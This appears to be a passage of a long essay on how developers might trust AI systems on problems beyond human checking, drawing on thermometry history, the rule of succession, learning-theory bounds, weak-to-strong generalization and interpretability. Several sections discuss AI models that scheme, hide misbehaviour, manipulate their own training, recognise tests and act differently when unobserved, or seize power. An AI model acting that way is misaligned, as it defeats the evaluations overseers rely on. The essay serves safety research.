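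Sometimes an instrument fails without giving any sign of it. Johann Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120 °F from a thermometer whose mercury had frozen. He trusted the reading because he believed that a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. Joseph Adam Braun did not see frozen mercury until 1759–60, in St Petersburg, and Thomas Hutchins did not put its freezing point at −40 °F until 1781–82. Human markers can fail in the same way, since a panel judging work beyond its competence still gives marks. Carlsmith, in the next essay of the same series, worries that developers who don't notice when their ability to evaluate starts to decline may soon be rewarding bad behaviour.

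The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes how the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured high temperatures using clay, which shrinks when fired. He moulded pieces of clay to fit the widest part of a tapering brass gauge, heated them, and read the temperature from how far along the gauge the shrunken pieces would fit. To connect his scale with Fahrenheit's, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that the clay scale started at 1,077 °F and that each of its degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's.

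Wedgwood's conversion to Fahrenheit was badly wrong. Silver melted at 28 degrees on his clay scale, which he converted to 4,717 °F, but the modern value is about 1,763 °F. Cast iron melted at 130 degrees, which converts to 17,977 °F, hotter than the surface of the sun, but the modern value is below 2,200 °F.

Chang sets two conditions for extending a measurement into a new range. The new standard should agree with whatever people already know about that range, and with the old standard wherever both work. Wedgwood tried to meet the second condition for his clay thermometer by using the expansion of silver, but he had no good reason to think that silver expanded, or clay shrank, at a steady rate. Chang therefore considers the link between the standards unreliable.

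Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, weighing the ice it melted, or measuring the expansion of platinum or air. Each method assumed that some law still held at high temperatures, and Chang argues that none was better established than Wedgwood's clay method. Their main strength was that they roughly agreed with one another. Their estimates of silver's melting point ranged from 1,000 to 2,233 °F, all far below Wedgwood's 4,717 °F.

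The French physicist Henri Regnault later applied a stricter test of agreement by comparing thermometers of the same type. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another. This showed that the mercury thermometers could not all be right, though it didn't prove that the air thermometers were.

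The three-level proposal has less support than Wedgwood's bridge in one respect, because nobody has an instrument that works at level 3. The developer finds a regularity in the familiar range and assumes it continues, a strategy that Chang calls leapfrogging. To get a real overlap, the developer would need a second way to check answers that works at both levels 2 and 3. Later experiments are one candidate, and AI-assisted review may be another. The developer could compare each method with ordinary marking at level 2 and then use it at level 3. If several methods with different weaknesses agreed there, the developer would be in about as strong a position as Wedgwood's critics, and a much stronger one than Wedgwood.

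### What four successes are worth

Suppose a developer has five levels of checkable physics problems: school, first-year university, final-year university, graduate school, and research questions that experiments settled last year. It trains a model on the first level and tests it on the second, then trains a fresh copy on the first two and tests it on the third, and so on. The model passes all four tests by a standard the developer set beforehand. The next step would be to train on all five levels and move on to questions that are still open.

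The *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, turns such a record into a probability. It assumes that every step has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first step every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of four successes in a row is p⁴, so seeing them makes high values of p more likely than low ones. The probability density of p becomes 5p⁴, and the chance that the next step succeeds is the average of p under that density:

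P(next step succeeds) = ∫₀¹ p × 5p⁴ dp = 5/6.

After n successes and no failures, the general formulas are

P(next step succeeds) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

P(next m steps all succeed) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

After four successes, the developer can therefore be about 83 percent confident that the next step will succeed, but only about 33 percent confident that the next ten all will. To be 90 percent confident that the next ten will all succeed, it would first need 89 successes.

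Cutting the levels more finely doesn't help. If the developer divides each step into ten small ones, it has 40 successes instead of four, and the chance of passing the next small step is 41/42. But covering the same distance takes a hundred small steps, and the chance that all of them succeed is 41/141, or about 29 percent, slightly worse than the one in three for the larger steps. The chance depends mainly on how long the tested range is compared with the distance still to go.

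Counting passes also discards information. If the pass mark is 75 percent, scores of 94, 91, 86 and 78 percent are four successes, but each drop is larger than the last, so the next score will probably be a failure.

The most important condition is that the steps are alike in kind, as they clearly are in an example from Carlsmith. Throughout training, an AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and its developers train it not to press the button. It has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To test whether it will press the button when it first meets one, the developers can leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training in turn, and see whether the AI presses it when it first meets each group. If it doesn't, there is no special reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans,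 unless the AI is hiding something.

Doubt about whether the next physics step resembles the earlier ones lowers the developer's confidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the step is so different that the earlier successes are irrelevant, and that in this case the model is as likely to fail as to pass. The developer's confidence then drops from 83 to 77 percent. If the step is certainly of a new kind, n is zero and the rule gives its starting value of 1/2.

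### Whether the limit of human checking is a step like the others

There are good reasons to think that the step past the limit of human checking differs from the steps before it. Developers rarely stop training a model at the point where reliable marking stops. If they go on rewarding answers that convince reviewers, training beyond that point rewards persuasive answers whether or not they are true. Passing tests below the limit, however many, doesn't count against the possibility that the model has learned to give whatever answers reviewers approve, because true answers win approval there too. The problems also change, since open questions are open because the methods that settled the others did not work on them.

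However, the limit of human checking describes people rather than problems. When someone formalizes a proof and Lean accepts it, the problem goes from hard to checkable, although the proof hasn't changed. The limit also varies from person to person. A specialist can mark a problem in quantum field theory that a school teacher can't.

The developer also has some control over the training signal. In Carlsmith's design, the model gets no labels at level 2 during the test, just as it would get none at level 3. If the developer stops training where reliable marking ends, unlabelled problems on either side of that limit may differ only in difficulty. I don't think that difference is small, but it is the same kind of difference as at earlier steps.

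The model's answers may still depend on what people can check. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has plenty of information about that, so its behaviour could change at the limit of human checking even if the problems don't. A developer can look for such a change at the limits of less expert groups. It could train a model on problems that undergraduates mark reliably, using only their marks, and test it on problems that only professors can mark. Then it could train a model using professors' marks and test it on problems that only the few specialists in a narrow field can mark. If performance doesn't drop at any of these limits, a drop at the limit of all human checking becomes less likely. It remains possible, because somebody knows the answer in every such test, and a model that imitated the best-informed human would pass them all.

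Such tests run out at some level of ability, which depends on the subject. Sandwiching stops being possible once a system is better than the best experts. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on research finished after their training data ends. This keeps working at higher levels of ability because no expert needs to know the answer already. However, new tests arrive only as fast as research is finished, and they become less independent if AI systems do most of that research. In formal mathematics, where Lean checks the proofs, tests need not run out at any human level. They run out earliest for fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what forty experiments imply, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability at those tasks.

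### When each generation checks the next

Developers may not have to do all the checking themselves. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people first confirm that a fairly weak Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps produce the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. Before releasing each new agent, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the previous agent will be able to do the research needed to check it.

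Carlsmith also favours going one generation at a time. He thinks the discussion of AI safety has focused too much on a single leap from a modest system to a wildly superhuman one. Each generation only has to get the step to its successor right, rather than the whole leap.

However, a chain passes on its early mistakes. Wedgwood's conversion to Fahrenheit was wrong at the first link, and the error grew with every degree above it on his clay scale. If people wrongly clear Agent 4, they have much less reason to trust its evidence about Agent 5. If each assessment has a 95 percent chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is only about 60 percent. If the mistakes all have one common cause, that chance could be as high as 95 percent, but later generations would then be unlikely to discover an earlier one's mistake.

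Common causes do more damage within a single assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine Agent N writing ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that Agent N+1 is scheming start out even, and each paper's results are three times as likely if it is not scheming. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds against scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaving a risk of about one in 59,000. But suppose that after all ten papers there is still a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the odds are still even. The risk is then about 5 percent, nearly three thousand times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

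This can happen even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to similar agents, human reviewers with the same biases, and shared methods and assumptions. Some correlations are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may appear suddenly. For example, if Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. A developer could rely on a few key papers to keep the correlations simple, but would then have to trust the agent that chose them.

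People can test parts of this chain before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would measure how often reviewers miss errors that someone thought to plant, but not how often they miss a false theory that everyone involved believes.

### The test that could kill the testers

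So far, the worst result of a failed test for the developer has been a bad score. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that failure would be far worse in the test that matters most. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, Before, no AI is capable of killing everyone. In the second, After, one or more AIs could do so if they preferred to. They say developers have to align an AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, under conditions in which they could never test it. If it doesn't hold, everyone dies and nobody can learn from the failure.

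Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up, and nothing he can do there is much like ordering the army to intimidate parliament. They add that an AI's mind may change a great deal as it becomes more capable, and that its successors may be different again. Developers who study one AI to predict how another will behave with real power are therefore relying on an untested theory of how such minds change.

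Carlsmith calls the same problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides the situations an AI may face into safe inputs, which developers can use for training and testing, and dangerous inputs, which give the AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Developers need the AI to behave well on the dangerous inputs but can learn only from the safe ones. The AI has to get it right on the first try each time it moves to a new set of dangerous inputs.

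Carlsmith accepts that this evidence is out of reach, but he doesn't think this makes empirical research inadequate, because such research can sometimes accurately predict cases nobody has observed. For example, he is confident that his friend Bob won't stab him with a butcher knife, and he doesn't need to test this by handing Bob one. Engineers have also succeeded at some complicated projects the first time it mattered, such as the moon landing. An AI also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every conceivable one.

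The reply refutes the general claim that nobody can predict behaviour they haven't tested. How much it helps with AI depends on whether an AI is more like Bob handed a kitchen knife or Bob handed a country. Carlsmith's confidence about the knife rests on what he knows about Bob and on long experience of people handing one another knives. Very few people have been handed a country, and their record is poor. There is no record of how AIs behave when they have a real chance to seize power.

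Carlsmith himself warns that power may corrupt an AI, that new options may show its good behaviour was brittle, and that new kinds of reflection may change it in strange ways. Researchers can study safe versions of all three, but these may leave out what matters. He therefore advises developers not to increase an AI's abilities at the same time as they first expose it to dangerous options. It is easier to predict what a kind and honest person will do with a chance to steal your money than what they will do after taking a drug that makes them much more intelligent.

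Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of physics to show how a good record can mislead. Newtonian mechanics passed test after test for two centuries, but anyone who relied on it to send cargo between stars at close to the speed of light would have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for the moon landing but not for the interstellar cargo, because the cargo travels at a much larger fraction of the speed of light. At the speed of an Apollo spacecraft, about 11 kilometres per second, the relativistic correction is less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light it is about 15 percent. Anyone who knows that speed is the variable that matters can tell how far a new case lies from the tested ones. Nobody yet knows the corresponding variable for AI systems, so nobody can say whether the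 move from safe to dangerous inputs is a short step or a long one. Carlsmith's real disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares seems to be about the size of that step, and neither side has a measurement that would settle it.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book dwells on reactors and spacecraft that had accidents and leaves out the many that worked. It also doubts that there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost, since experience with AI so far doesn't suggest one. A comment on the post replies that even if AI improves continuously, people still have to generalize from failures they can observe to failures that would kill them.

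Gradual progress can narrow the gap, though the comment is right that it doesn't close it. Each system that is somewhat dangerous but can't kill everyone gives people a failure they can survive and study. Smaller steps help only if they extend the range of survivable failures, which is why dividing the physics levels more finely did not improve the developer's odds.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that none of his argument is about anything being "impossible in principle". He imagines that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He claims that people don't have that knowledge and can't acquire it by the usual method of failing and trying again.

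### Danger and disguise

Some claims are untestable in practice because the test would be too dangerous. Giving an AI real power over a country would soon show how it uses that power, but it could do the country serious harm. A single good result would also be limited evidence, since the AI might pass up one opportunity to misuse its power and take a better one later.

Some tests are safe but hard to set up, such as testing how a system acts when it believes nobody is watching. A physicist may want to know whether a model fudges a calculation that it expects no one to read. Finding out would endanger nobody, but someone has to observe the model while it believes it is unobserved. This is possible in principle because the belief can be false, and shop managers check on their staff in the same way by secretly hiring customers. It is difficult in practice, and becomes more so as systems get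 better at telling whether they are being observed. Models sometimes recognise tests, which makes their behaviour weaker evidence of how they act unobserved. The forum post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* suggests that today's best systems probably do recognise them.

Solving the second difficulty would largely solve the first. If a system could not distinguish an imitation from the real situation, developers could test it on the imitation with nothing at stake. Carlsmith thinks this would be a huge help but doubts that anyone can count on it with an AI smarter than the people testing it. Making the laboratory more secure does not make it harder for the system to tell that it is in a laboratory.

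All these methods assume that the next step resembles the earlier ones in whatever made them succeed. Developers can test this assumption on checkable problems by predicting the result of each step before they take it. They can also look for failures at the limit of what less expert markers can check. For the first step that gives an AI real power, they can study only safe steps that seem similar, and Carlsmith suspects that it will always be partly a step into the unknown.

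## Whether learning theory can stand in for the missing tests

A developer who cannot run a test may still be able to prove what its result would be. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that supplies such proofs. In a typical theorem, if the training examples came from a certain kind of source and the learner worked in a certain way, the learner's error on new cases will probably be below a certain number. The developer can apply the theorem without knowing the answers to the new cases, but must know that its conditions hold.

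### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

Some well-known results seem to rule out using learning theory in place of the missing tests. In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Wolpert took to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 methods of guessing from past days. Each method gets all three days right in one history, two days in three histories, one day in three histories, and no days in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is right half the time.

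The same arithmetic applies to hard problems. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible answer keys, and any system's average score across all of them is five out of ten, whatever it learned from checkable problems.

This average treats every answer key as equally likely, so the answers to checkable problems carry no information about the hard ones. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, critics soon pointed out that this assumption describes a random universe in which learning is impossible. In such a universe, neither an AI system nor a physicist could do better than guess about black holes. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers one algorithm must justify believing that the universe is not like that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify his own assumption, and that he has given no good reason to think the universe has any probability distribution over learning situations.

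A weaker result, which doesn't need the averaging, is that every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. But most algorithms that people use also need a *model*, meaning here a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. Learning theory can show that, whichever set the user supplies, choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data is a better method than choosing the one with the most. It can't show that the set contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a justification relative to the model, and adds that no model has an absolute justification. A theorem about hard problems therefore always depends on some assumption about which rules are worth considering.

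### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

The standard guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Hard problems don't. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for cases where the two sources differ, as when a company trains a spam filter on one group's email and uses it on someone else's. It covers yes-or-no questions and any rule from a fixed class of candidates:

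error on hard problems ≤ error on easy problems + ½ × distance + λ.

(The full version adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

A developer can measure the error on easy problems with an ordinary test. For any two rules in the class, the developer can also compare how often they disagree on easy problems with how often they disagree on hard ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. Measuring it requires a supply of hard problems but not their answers, because the developer can count disagreements without knowing which rule is right. The last quantity, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on easy and hard problems that any single rule in the class achieves. Calculating λ requires the correct answers to the hard problems.

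To prove the bound, call the rule that achieves λ the joint rule. On hard problems, the trained model's error rate is at most the joint rule's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on easy problems plus half the distance. They can disagree on an easy problem only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on easy problems is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

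Suppose a model gets 5 percent of easy questions wrong, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 0.02. Its error rate on the hard questions is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17, so it must get at least 83 percent of them right. If λ is 0.5, the bound is 0.65, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The model might still do well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Without answers to the hard questions, the developer can't measure anything that would distinguish the two cases.

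A large class makes this worse. Suppose the class includes both the truth rule and the approval rule, which agree on every easy question but disagree on 30 percent of the hard ones. Then λ is zero, because the truth rule makes no errors, but this one pair makes half the distance at least 0.30. A large neural network can represent a very wide range of rules, probably including pairs that agree on all the easy questions and disagree on almost all the hard ones. Half the distance would then be close to 1, and the bound would be useless. Restricting the class reduces the distance, but it may also exclude every rule that is right about both easy and hard questions, which raises λ.

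*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the need for a small λ. In one of its examples, a thousand easy problems and a thousand hard ones alternate along a line. The right answer is "no" to every easy problem and "yes" to every hard one. Each candidate rule answers "yes" up to some cut-off point and "no" beyond it. Easy and hard problems are so evenly mixed that half the distance is only 0.001. Yet the rule that always answers "no" gets every easy problem right and every hard problem wrong, and λ is almost 1.

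In this example, each question has the same right answer in training and in use. Researchers call this condition *covariate shift* and often rely on it. Physics satisfies it automatically, since the truth about black holes doesn't depend on who asks, but the example shows that the condition isn't enough.

The proof covers every possible algorithm by comparing two worlds with the same easy answers and the same hard questions. The answer to every hard question is "yes" in one world and "no" in the other. An algorithm given no answers to the hard questions receives identical data in both worlds, so its rule must be wrong on at least half of the hard questions in one of them. A similar construction shows that a small λ is not enough without a small distance.

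A developer might try to narrow the gap by giving more weight to the checkable problems that most resemble the hard ones. In one of the paper's examples, this lowers the error on the hard problems from 100 percent to almost zero, but in another, with the same training data and the same unlabelled questions, it raises the error from zero to almost 100 percent.

### A learner that can decline

All known methods for computing the distance take exponential time, even for simple classes of rules. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids computing it. Its learner receives labelled easy problems and unlabelled hard ones, and either outputs a rule or declines. Any rule it outputs must have low error on the hard problems, except with small probability. A learner that always declined would meet this requirement, so the definition also requires the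 learner to output a rule almost always when the hard problems have the same distribution as the easy ones.

One of their methods can be illustrated on a sheet of paper. Each problem is a point, and the true rule is a straight line through the centre, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Suppose the labelled easy problems determine the line's direction to within one degree. All the lines still possible give the same answers everywhere except in two thin wedges. The learner counts the hard problems that fall in the wedges. If only 1 percent do, any of these lines will get at most about 1 percent of the hard problems wrong, however much the hard problems differ from the easy ones in other ways. If 40 percent do, the learner declines.

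So a developer can sometimes test, without labels for any hard cases, whether the answers to easy cases determine the answers to hard ones. Efficient tests exist for straight boundaries, decision trees and a few other classes, all far simpler than the rules a language model can represent. For some classes, no efficient test exists. One example is the class of *monotone* rules, in which adding a feature to a case can never change the answer from "yes" to "no". Klivans and colleagues prove that, when the number of features d is sufficiently large, certifying monotone rules takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples. If a thousand features are enough for the theorem to apply, that is about a trillion examples.

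The picture with the wedges also assumes that one line classifies both easy and hard problems correctly, which makes λ zero. If λ is larger, the guarantee weakens to some multiple of λ plus a small error. In one of the general theorems the multiple is 32, so even a λ of 0.02 gives a guarantee no better than 0.64.

No learner can avoid this dependence on λ. Suppose the hard questions look just like the easy ones but every right answer is reversed. The learner receives the same data whether or not the answers are reversed, so it has to accept in both cases, and its rule then fails on almost every reversed question. Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived, since the training data contain too little information about the new answers for any method to work. A milder version seems quite possible in physics, where a regularity that holds in every textbook problem may fail near a black hole.

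### When disagreement measures improvement

Theorems about weak-to-strong generalization start from flawed labels on the hard problems themselves. The clearest of them is in Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It concerns numerical answers, such as estimates of the melting points of compounds that nobody has made. The error is the average squared difference from the true values. The strong model already has its own internal description of each compound from earlier training, and fine-tuning selects one function of that description from a permitted set. The student is the permitted function whose estimates come closest to the supervisor's. The theorem is

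student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's estimates and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the student's error is at most 9.

Anyone can measure the misfit without knowing any melting points. So under the theorem's assumptions, a developer could learn that the student has improved on its supervisor by at least 16, even if nobody knows how accurate either is. The validation circle seems to make such knowledge impossible.

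The proof treats the supervisor's estimates, the student's estimates and the true values as three points, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their values. The permitted functions form a *convex* region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region contains the true values, and the student is the point in the region closest to the supervisor.

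The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would reach a permitted point closer to the supervisor, but the student is already the closest permitted point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the theorem.

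Developers can satisfy some of the assumptions by choice. The region is convex if they adjust only the model's last linear layer. They can also draw the problems for labelling from the same source as the problems that arise in use. The basic theorem requires the student to be exactly the closest permitted function. A second theorem in the paper allows for a limited number of labels, but adds error terms that shrink as that number grows.

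The second theorem also relaxes the assumption that the permitted set contains the truth. It adds a term that depends on how far the nearest permitted function is from the truth, but only someone with the true answers can measure that distance. If the supervisor is perfect and the student can't represent the right function, the misfit of 16 is entirely the student's error. A developer who relied on the basic theorem would then conclude that the student's error was 16 lower than the supervisor's, when it was actually 16 higher.

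The student may also be able to represent too much. If the permitted set includes the supervisor's exact estimates, with their mistakes, then those estimates are the closest point, the misfit is zero, and the student learns to copy them. Within this theory, a student improves on its supervisor only by failing to reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. This makes precise the worry of Burns and colleagues that future models may find human errors easy to imitate.

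Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly on synthetic and real data with known answers. Later work extends the theorem to more realistic settings. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to classification, where answers are categories instead of numbers. They observe that the strong model's class is often not convex in practice, so they blend several strong models, which adds an error that vanishes as the number of models grows. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the convexity requirement. They find that a gain is more likely when the student approximates a certain average of the teacher's possible answers. Averaging can remove errors that differ between possible teachers, but not errors they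 all share.

### Newer theorems and real models

Other theorems attribute the student's improvement to an advantage it has over its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier work assumed that the student could represent more than the teacher, penalized complicated rules more strongly or differently, or stopped training before absorbing the teacher's errors. The paper studies a student with none of these advantages. This student learns from a limited number of the teacher's labels, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly.

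Developers know how large their models are, how many labels they used and when they stopped training, but not which settings are right for problems without known answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple network that teaches a slightly more complex one. With plenty of data, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early on, but further training can make it worse. With little data, whether the student succeeds depends on the amount, and the threshold depends on how strongly the inputs signal the true answer compared with noise. Nobody can measure that signal for open questions in physics.

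*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) reports that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to about a quarter of its previous value. The result holds for two-layer networks whose first layer stays random and for one simple kind of target, and it assumes the random features can be treated as Gaussian. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

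*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies similar models and finds that a student can always improve on its teacher's rate of learning if the teacher's errors come mainly from variance, meaning chance differences in the data it received. Physicists' belief in the aether was not that kind of error. The paper also proves that a student can reduce systematic error under certain conditions. Neither result applies directly to language models, which, unlike these simple models, learn their features during training.

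Theorems about input length come closer to the architecture of real language models, which are *transformers*. They concern whether a model trained on short inputs can handle longer ones, for example when deciding whether a string contains more a's than b's. The leading theory expresses tasks as programs in a small language called C-RASP to predict which ones a transformer will still perform correctly on longer inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive framework its authors know of.

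For programs below a given size, there is always some input length such that success on every input up to that length guarantees success at every length. This is because there are only finitely many such programs, and any two that behave differently must differ on some input of finite length. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general, so testers have no general way to know when they have tested long enough inputs. Anyone who could compute the length could also decide whether two programs always agree, by running both on every input up to that length, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair.

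The same paper gives a computable length for a restricted version of C-RASP, which matches transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, but this length grows exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* proves that the number of examples needed for such tasks is also exponential in the size of the smallest program that solves them. If the number doubled with every symbol, a program of 100 symbols would need about 10^30 examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) works out how the number and length of the examples trade off, and finds that a few long ones can be more useful than many short ones. It does not cover how training finds a model, and whether realistic numerical bounds are possible remains an open question.

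To apply these bounds, we need some idea of how large a program the task requires. For comparing a's and b's, anyone with some training can write the program and use it to check the model's answers. Nobody can write the program for the black hole question, so we would have to guess its size from problems we can check. That guess may be too low, perhaps because open questions need longer programs.

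### Forecasts that earn trust from their record

People can also trust a theory without a proof if it has predicted enough results correctly. Bowkis and colleagues hope to build this kind of trust in predictions of how well a training proxy will transfer to the true task. To practise such predictions on completed research, they suggest using weaker models, whose training data end earlier, so that more of the research was published after that date.

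Forecasters would have to publish their predictions before the experiments and report all of them, including the failures. They would also have to beat simple alternatives. Suppose a theory gives each of 20 new training methods a 90 percent chance of reaching a set accuracy on harder problems, while a rule of thumb gives each of them 70 percent. If 18 methods succeed and the outcomes are independent, the record favours the theory by

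(0.9 ÷ 0.7)^18 × (0.1 ÷ 0.3)^2 ≈ 10 to 1.

If only 14 of the 20 forecasts succeed, the result favours the rule of thumb by about 22 to 1. Twenty forecasts can be enough to choose between two theories, but they provide little evidence about rare and serious errors.

Forecasts that vary from case to case would be better evidence than a uniform 90 percent. OpenAI's weak-to-strong students did much better on language tasks than in reward modelling. If a theory had predicted this difference in advance, its forecast for the next task would deserve some trust, especially if the theory also explained why the methods fail where they do.

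The theorems already provide some material for such a record. The misfit predicted the size of the gains in the experiments by Charikar and colleagues, and C-RASP can be used to predict the tasks on which transformers will generalize to longer inputs. Both concern narrow tasks with known answers, which is very different from forecasting performance in open-ended research. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still listed practice on completed research and a mechanistic understanding of generalization as future work.

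The theorems extend from checkable problems to hard ones by assuming that some rule the model could learn is right about both. Developers can test this assumption on open questions that experiments later settle, but with a random sample of those answers they could measure the model's error directly and would not need the bound. A forecasting science assumes instead that whatever made its predictions accurate on checkable problems still governs the hard ones. Researchers can test this where answers eventually arrive, and on problems that experts can check but less expert markers cannot. For questions that nobody ever settles, they would have to rely on the limits stated in the theory itself, as physicists use an object's speed to judge whether Newton's laws are accurate enough.

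## Whether knowing a model's internal workings can stand in for the missing tests

Toxicologists cannot test whether a substance causes cancer in people by feeding it to them, so they feed it to rats. But rats differ from people in many ways, and to know whether rats are a good guide for a given substance, a toxicologist seems to need the same facts about people that the rat tests were meant to provide. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The validation circle has the same structure, with checkable problems in place of the rats and hard problems in place of the people.

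One response is to assume that rats resemble people unless there is reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that ignorance then makes the extrapolation easier to justify, because a researcher who knows less about either species has fewer reasons for doubt. The same is true of a developer who trusts a model on black holes because he knows of no reason it should fail there.

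Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. For example, a substance causes cancer through a chain of steps. A researcher who has traced the whole chain in rats can compare rats and people only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. If any difference at earlier, hidden steps would show up at a later, visible one, then finding that the later step is the same in both species is evidence that the earlier steps are too.

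His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on crops such as peanuts and maize. Scientists knew that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but had not found this effect in mice. People with more exposure to aflatoxins get more cancer, but other differences in their lives might explain this. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rat liver cells the poison also attached to DNA, and these cells had unusually many mutations of one kind. Human cells in a dish showed the same kind of mutation. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model for humans without giving aflatoxin to volunteers.

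However, some studies have found that aflatoxins do cause cancer in infant mice, and Trott notes that a sceptic would also want tests on cultured rat cells, because the comparison was between living rats and cultured human cells. The case still shows how partial knowledge of a mechanism can break the circle.

A developer has one advantage over the toxicologist. The same network answers both the exam questions and the black hole question, and the developer can record every number it computes in either case, even without knowing the right answer. But developers mostly don't understand what the numbers mean. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out by working out the algorithms that training has built into a network.

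### A network that adds on a circle

One of the clearest successes in interpretability research involves arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was trained on the answers to about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these and failed on the rest, but much later in training it began to get the rest right too.

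The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka ÷ 113, where k is a whole number that determines how many times the sequence goes round. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This gives it the angle for a + b. It scores each possible answer c by

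cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. The network does this for a handful of values of k and adds up the scores, which makes the correct answer stand out from the others. To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. Performance collapsed when they removed the values of k that the network relied on, and improved slightly when they removed the others.

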